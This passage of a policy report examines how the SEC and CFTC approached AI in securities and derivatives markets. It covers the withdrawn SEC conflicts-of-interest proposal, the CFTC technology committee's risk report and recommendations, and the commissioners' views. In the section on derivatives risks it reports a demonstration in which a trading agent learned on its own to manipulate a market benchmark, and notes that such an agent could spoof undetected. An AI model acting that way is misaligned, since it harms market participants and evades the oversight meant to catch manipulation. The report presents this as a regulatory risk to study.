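Peirce quoted the SEC's estimates that a firm with simple tools would need 25 hours to comply at first and 12.5 hours a year afterwards, while a firm with complex tools would need 350 hours and then 175. She found these figures hard to reconcile with the procedures the SEC described, and expected small firms to give up useful technology. For one employee, 350 hours is about nine weeks of work, which does seem low for a broker that would have to test and document dozens of models.

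Both dissenters thought existing rules were sufficient, and much of the industry had said the same in 2021. Wealthfront, an automated adviser, wrote that the current framework was adequate and that regulation should be technology-neutral. Morgan Stanley suggested that any new guidance take the form of "principles-based, technology neutral adjustments", which is close to what Behnam's CFTC later did. After the proposal came out, the ICI, the trade association for investment funds, called it broad and noted that it would hold brokers and advisers to essentially identical standards.

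Gensler replied that the existing duties apply when a firm gives advice or makes a recommendation, and an app can influence people without doing either. A 2021 letter to the SEC from the broker Robinhood supports his point. Robinhood, whose customers choose their own trades, wrote that Regulation Best Interest does not apply to that model.

Uyeda replied that if there was a gap, the SEC should have written a rule for that gap alone. Such a rule would have covered the trading app but not advisers' spreadsheets. The SEC had listed a version of it, limited to brokers' interactions that are not recommendations, among the alternatives to its proposal. It would have met much of the criticism about breadth while keeping most of what Gensler wanted, though it would not have changed how advisers handle conflicts in their own software.

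Some members of Congress questioned whether the SEC had the power to act. In a letter published by Rep. Wagner's office, they accused the agency of using the attention around AI as a pretext for replacing Regulation Best Interest, and said it should ask Congress for explicit authority if it wanted to regulate technology. The SEC relied on a Dodd-Frank Act provision that lets it restrict conflicts of interest it considers contrary to the public interest. The provision is broadly worded, but Peirce also doubted that it covered brokers' dealings with customers beyond recommendations.

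### The case for going further

Supporters of new rules had also made their case in 2021. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, was among several groups that warned of harm to investors if the SEC did not act. The association of state securities regulators asked for guidance on when a prompt counts as a recommendation, and wanted that guidance to focus on how technology affects investors' behavior rather than on particular features. Unlike Gensler's rule, the proposal from the University of Miami's investor rights clinic relied on disclosure: brokers would flag trades where the firm was likely to act against the customer's position.

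The proposal's definition of a conflict covered the interests of the firm and of individuals who work for it, but not those of affiliated companies. The Schwab case, however, centered on revenue for an affiliate. The SEC acknowledged that many of its cases had involved affiliates and asked whether it should extend the rule to them.

The proposed rule also addressed only conflicts of interest. If bad data led an app to recommend a rival's expensive fund over the firm's own cheaper one, the customer would lose just as much, but the rule would not apply because the error did not favor the firm. It also would not have dealt with many firms' models selling in response to the same signal. Uyeda mentioned concerns that AI could damage market integrity, and observed that the proposal focused instead on conflicts, which the SEC had already covered thoroughly.

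### Withdrawal

The SEC never held a final vote on the rule. On 12 June 2025, after Gensler had left, it withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (SEC, 2025), the commission said it did not intend to issue final rules on any of the 14 and that any future action in these areas would start with a new proposal. It did not say whether it had accepted the dissenters' arguments.

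Two of the other withdrawn proposals were also relevant to firms' use of AI. One would have required advisers to meet minimum standards before outsourcing certain functions, which could have included renting a model from a software company. The other would have set an SEC standard for getting customers the best available terms on their trades. It was relevant because the predictive data analytics proposal left out order routing, where brokers are instead subject to an older duty of best execution.

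The duties that Peirce and Uyeda considered sufficient remain in force. Regulation Best Interest applies if the trading app recommends a stock to a retail customer. If the app only reports that the stock is up 9%, the broker must still follow the rules against fraud and the rules on communications with the public, but it has no general duty to remove its own revenue from the formula used to choose the message.

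## What the CFTC's technology advisers and other commissioners wanted

Peirce and Uyeda argued that existing duties covered the harm that worried Gensler. The CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee (TAC) wanted the CFTC to test that kind of claim by comparing the risks of AI with existing rules and identifying any risks the rules don't cover. The committee also wanted the CFTC to consider a risk management framework for AI, which might eventually become a binding rule.

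The committee can only advise the CFTC, which created it in 1999. The committee had gone dormant before Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero revived it in September 2022 and brought in AI specialists, according to the CFTC's press release on the committee's report (CFTC 2024). (Brookings wrongly says on its website that she founded it in 1999.)

A 13-member subcommittee drafted the report. Its co-chairs were Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings and Todd Smith of the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body. Its members included a derivatives specialist from Better Markets, IBM's head of AI ethics and a lawyer from the crypto company Circle. The full committee adopted the report on 2 May 2024 by 19 votes to none, with one abstention, according to the transcript, CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024).

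### Risks in derivatives markets

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Financial Markets*, which the CFTC published, the subcommittee wrote that it lacked direct knowledge of which CFTC-regulated entities use AI, and that firms that disclose their use do not always make clear what type they use. It therefore started from risks already familiar in industry, government and academia and matched them to five areas of a firm's business, from trading to back-office work. It did not estimate how likely any of these risks are.

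One risk is that nobody can explain how a model reached its result. A firm might be unable to give a logical reason for changing its margin model or leaving it unchanged. Opacity can also hide bias, such as the subcommittee's example of a system that consistently calculates higher margin for minority-owned counterparties.

Bad data can also cause a model to make errors. If a firm uses AI to scan the news for signs of trouble at a bank that holds its money, someone could publish false stories to make the system react.

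Some risks grow as more firms make the same choice. A few companies supply the most advanced models, so an outage at one of them could leave many brokers and clearinghouses unable to do business or meet their regulatory duties. Firms that trade on similar models, like the ten funds, may all sell at once and deepen a fall in prices, a risk the subcommittee called "procyclicality".

It cited as a precedent the August 2012 software malfunction at the trading firm Knight Capital, which caused widespread market disruption. That case supports strong controls on automated trading in general more than anything specific to AI. Michael Wellman, a University of Michigan computer scientist and member of the subcommittee, presented more relevant evidence to the TAC in January 2024. He showed a trading strategy that had learned by trial and error to manipulate a market benchmark, although its designer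 had not directed it to. His demonstration makes it more plausible that an agent could learn to spoof without anyone intending it. An exchange might not catch such an agent. The subcommittee noted that regulators can use machine learning to detect manipulation, but manipulators can also use it to avoid detection.

### The five recommendations

The subcommittee first recommended that the CFTC hold a public roundtable and that its staff ask firms directly how they use AI. The second recommendation was to consider an AI risk management framework for the sector, following the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The third was to list existing rules that bear on AI and use the list to identify gaps. The fourth was to set up a process for aligning AI policy with the SEC, the Treasury and other agencies, since many firms register with both the CFTC and the SEC. The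 last was to send staff to domestic and international discussions of AI and, where possible, to find money for technical expertise.

The framework would have affected firms most. The CFTC's *Minutes of the May 2, 2024, Meeting* (2024) describes NIST's version as voluntary, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The swap dealer whose AI system reads contracts and sends margin demands would govern the system by naming trained people who are responsible for it and can switch it off. They would map its risks by recording which contracts it reads, who supplied it and who loses money if it errs. They would then measure how often its demands differ from what the contracts require, and manage the problem by correcting the system, limiting its use or returning the work to clerks.

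The CFTC advisory told such a dealer only to confirm "adequate performance". The NIST framework would have given the dealer a way to judge this and a record to show an examiner, but not an acceptable error rate. The dealer and the examiner could still disagree about whether one wrong demand in a thousand was too many.

### How a gap analysis would work

One risk in the report is reliance on AI suppliers outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. Staff could begin analyzing it with a case in which 40 futures brokers rent the same model to decide which customers must post more margin, and the supplier's service fails on a day when prices are falling fast.

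Staff would next collect the rules that might apply. One is Regulation 1.11, which requires a futures broker to have a risk management program that considers "technological" risks, along with policies on testing and supervising automated trading programs. The broker must also send regulators periodic reports on its risk exposure.

For each rule, staff would ask what it would have required a broker to do before the failure. Regulation 1.11 presumably requires each broker to consider an outage, but it is less clear how much a broker must find out about the supplier's model. A small broker also has little power to make a large technology company share that information. A broker would probably not know that 39 others depended on the same service. The CFTC might work this out from the risk reports, but only if brokers named their suppliers in them.

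The last step is to match each finding to a remedy. Existing rules cover the broker's own planning, so they need no change. Staff guidance could settle what a broker should ask of its supplier. The shared dependence is a gap, and closing it might take a rule requiring brokers to report their critical suppliers to the agency. If the CFTC wanted authority over the supplier itself, it would probably have to ask Congress. The operational resilience proposal would have dealt only with the broker's side.

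### How far the report went

The subcommittee accepted that current rules probably cover many AI risks already, though not equally for every type of firm. It thought regulation 23.600, on swap dealers' risk management, covered "many if not all" areas of AI risk, but found that the rules for futures brokers left out many risks specific to AI.

The report recommended that the CFTC "consider" adopting a framework like NIST's, but it did not call for a rule based on one. The CFTC press release described a proposed rule as "a potential outcome". The law firm Mintz (2024) overstated this when it told clients that the report recommended guardrails "including through a rulemaking". The subcommittee came closest to asking for rules in a passage on generative AI. It wrote that if some firms cannot properly govern the data behind models they rent, the CFTC "may have to propose some rules or guidance"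 that balance the firms' need for information against the suppliers' intellectual property.

The subcommittee advised against starting with the simpler option of adding AI risks, such as bias in training data, to the list that firms' risk programs must already consider. It reasoned that managing AI takes people from across a firm, including the business side, which might try to override the independent risk managers. Firms would also have to decide where a person must review a model's work and how to handle suppliers with more bargaining power than they have. Because the answers vary from firm to firm, the subcommittee preferred that the CFTC consult on governance standards before imposing specific requirements. It wanted any framework to be "principles-based without sacrificing rigor".

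That is a reasonable argument about the order of work, but its end point is vague. At the meeting, a member asked whether the government, the firm or an outside auditor would apply the NIST framework. Turner Lee answered that this was still undecided. She added that "we're not at the stage of hardcore regulation yet", though much future regulation might build on the framework.

Sunil Cutinho, chief information officer of the exchange operator CME Group, cast the only abstention. He found the report confusing because it did not separate AI as a discipline from generative AI. He also objected to treating AI as distinct from other technology when firms already had governance bodies and risk frameworks. Jonah Crane, a partner at the advisory firm Klaros Group, shared some of these concerns but said that practitioners had long struggled to apply existing frameworks to AI. He read the report as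 suggesting ways to fit AI into them.

Justin Slaughter, policy director at the crypto investor Paradigm, disputed the principle behind Cutinho's objection, calling truly technology-neutral regulation "something of a fantasy." He supported the report partly because it was not neutral. He overstated his case, since the five-year record-keeping duty is neutral. His point is stronger for the spoofing ban, because that rule depends on intent.

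### What the CFTC had done by January 2025

On 10 December 2024, Goldsmith Romero said that the CFTC was "proceeding with implementing some of these recommendations", but she did not say which (*Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero*). In the table, "not found" means that the step does not appear in the staff advisory or the commissioners' statements. The agency may still have worked on it internally.

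| Recommendation | Evidence by January 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Public roundtable and outreach | A staff task force spoke with firms and AI suppliers; no sign of a public roundtable on AI | Partly done |
| AI risk management framework based on NIST's | The advisory tells exchanges and clearinghouses to follow accepted standards, without naming NIST | Not found |
| Inventory of rules and gap analysis | The advisory lists some of the rules that apply; no sign of a gap analysis | Partly done |
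| Alignment with other agencies | The task force consulted US and foreign regulators; no sign of a lasting process | Partly done |
| Staff expertise | The CFTC had a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer; no sign of extra money for expertise | Partly done |

The committee deserves little of the credit, because Behnam's task force, his agency's request for comment and his appointment of Kaouk all came before its vote. The clearest link is in the advisory, where CFTC staff cited the report and wrote that they had reviewed the committee's materials.

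The advisory still falls well short of the inventory the committee had in mind. Staff did not cite regulation 23.600, which the subcommittee thought covered swap dealers' AI risks best. They started with likely uses of AI and reminded firms which rules continue to apply, whereas a gap analysis means starting with a risk and checking whether any rule applies. For the clearinghouse chatbot, staff would also have had to identify which rule, if any, protects members' data.

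### The other commissioners

Goldsmith Romero and Kristin Johnson were Democrats, like Behnam, while Summer Mersinger and Caroline Pham were Republicans. None of the four criticized Behnam's approach in their speeches on the TAC's work and AI policy, though Goldsmith Romero and Johnson proposed steps that went beyond it.

Mersinger's position was the closest to Behnam's. In recorded remarks for the May meeting, she said that "intervention before investigation is a dangerous recipe for regulatory overreach" and that the CFTC's rules must remain technology-neutral. She argued that rules about a particular technology would soon become outdated. She wanted the agency to gather facts, apply them to its existing rules and then consider whether the rules needed to change. That approach is compatible with the committee's gap analysis, and she did not rule out new rules.

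Pham also preferred existing tools, but she specified which ones. She called model risk management "key" to governing AI. In this practice, long familiar to banks, someone independent checks a model before use and periodically afterwards. For AI in trading, she suggested looking to existing controls on algorithmic trading. Her approach would suit a pricing model with a measurable error better than a chatbot whose answers vary with the wording of a question. The subcommittee had a similar concern that the most advanced models might need more intensive risk management than firms' existing programs provide.

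Goldsmith Romero wanted the CFTC to use NIST's AI framework much as it uses NIST's cybersecurity framework for its cyber requirements. That comparison makes the recommendation more specific than it was in the report, because it suggests that NIST's work could inform what the agency requires of firms. She still described the recommendations as high-level principles "rather than prescriptive", and had herself concentrated on basic practices such as governance, training and testing. She had also led the staff who drafted the operational resilience proposal, so she and Behnam both backed the CFTC's main attempt at a binding rule on technology risk.

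Johnson had the most detailed program. In February 2024, *Building A Regulatory Framework for AI in Financial Markets* (Johnson, 2024) outlined principles for judging any trading technology, "regardless of form". They cover, for example, whether a firm's staff can understand and replicate the technology's trading results, what stops a program that learns from experience from starting to spoof, and whether managers understand enough to supervise it. They also cover whether the cost of critical technology has let a few firms dominate the market, which no firm can determine by checking its own systems. The replication test could be the most demanding. Read strictly, it would keep firms from trading with models that nobody can fully explain, the same difficulty that Gensler's proposal ran into.

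She also called for heavier penalties for people who deliberately use AI to commit fraud, manipulate markets or evade the rules. In *Articulating an Agenda for Regulating AI*, published in May, Johnson (2024) based this on the Commodity Exchange Act's requirement that penalties relate to the gravity of the offense. If AI lets a fraudster reach more victims or do more damage, the offense is graver. But on that reasoning the CFTC could already seek larger penalties for greater damage, whatever tool caused it. Singling out AI would mainly serve as a warning, and would be hard to reconcile with her commitment to technology neutrality. The heavier penalties also wouldn't apply when an AI agent learns to manipulate a market by itself, because they depend on deliberate misuse.

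Johnson's third proposal was a task force of eight financial regulators, including the CFTC, the SEC and the Federal Reserve, to share information on AI risks and help NIST's AI Safety Institute write guidelines for finance. This was more specific than the TAC's call for a process of alignment. She also wanted an enforcement task force on AI fraud. An advisory committee she sponsored was designing a survey of how firms use AI, which would have addressed the lack of information that had hampered the TAC.

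The CFTC staff's December advisory letter contained none of these measures, yet both Johnson and Behnam issued statements supporting it. Johnson's office had earlier commented on drafts of the request for comment, and she said that staff had adopted many of its suggestions. After Behnam left, she pursued coordination by other means. *Recap Of 2025 Regulators Roundtable On Financial Markets Innovation* (Johnson, 2025) describes a meeting she convened in London on 14 July 2025 with regulators from the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe. A separate session with industry followed, on supervision in the age of AI and digital assets.
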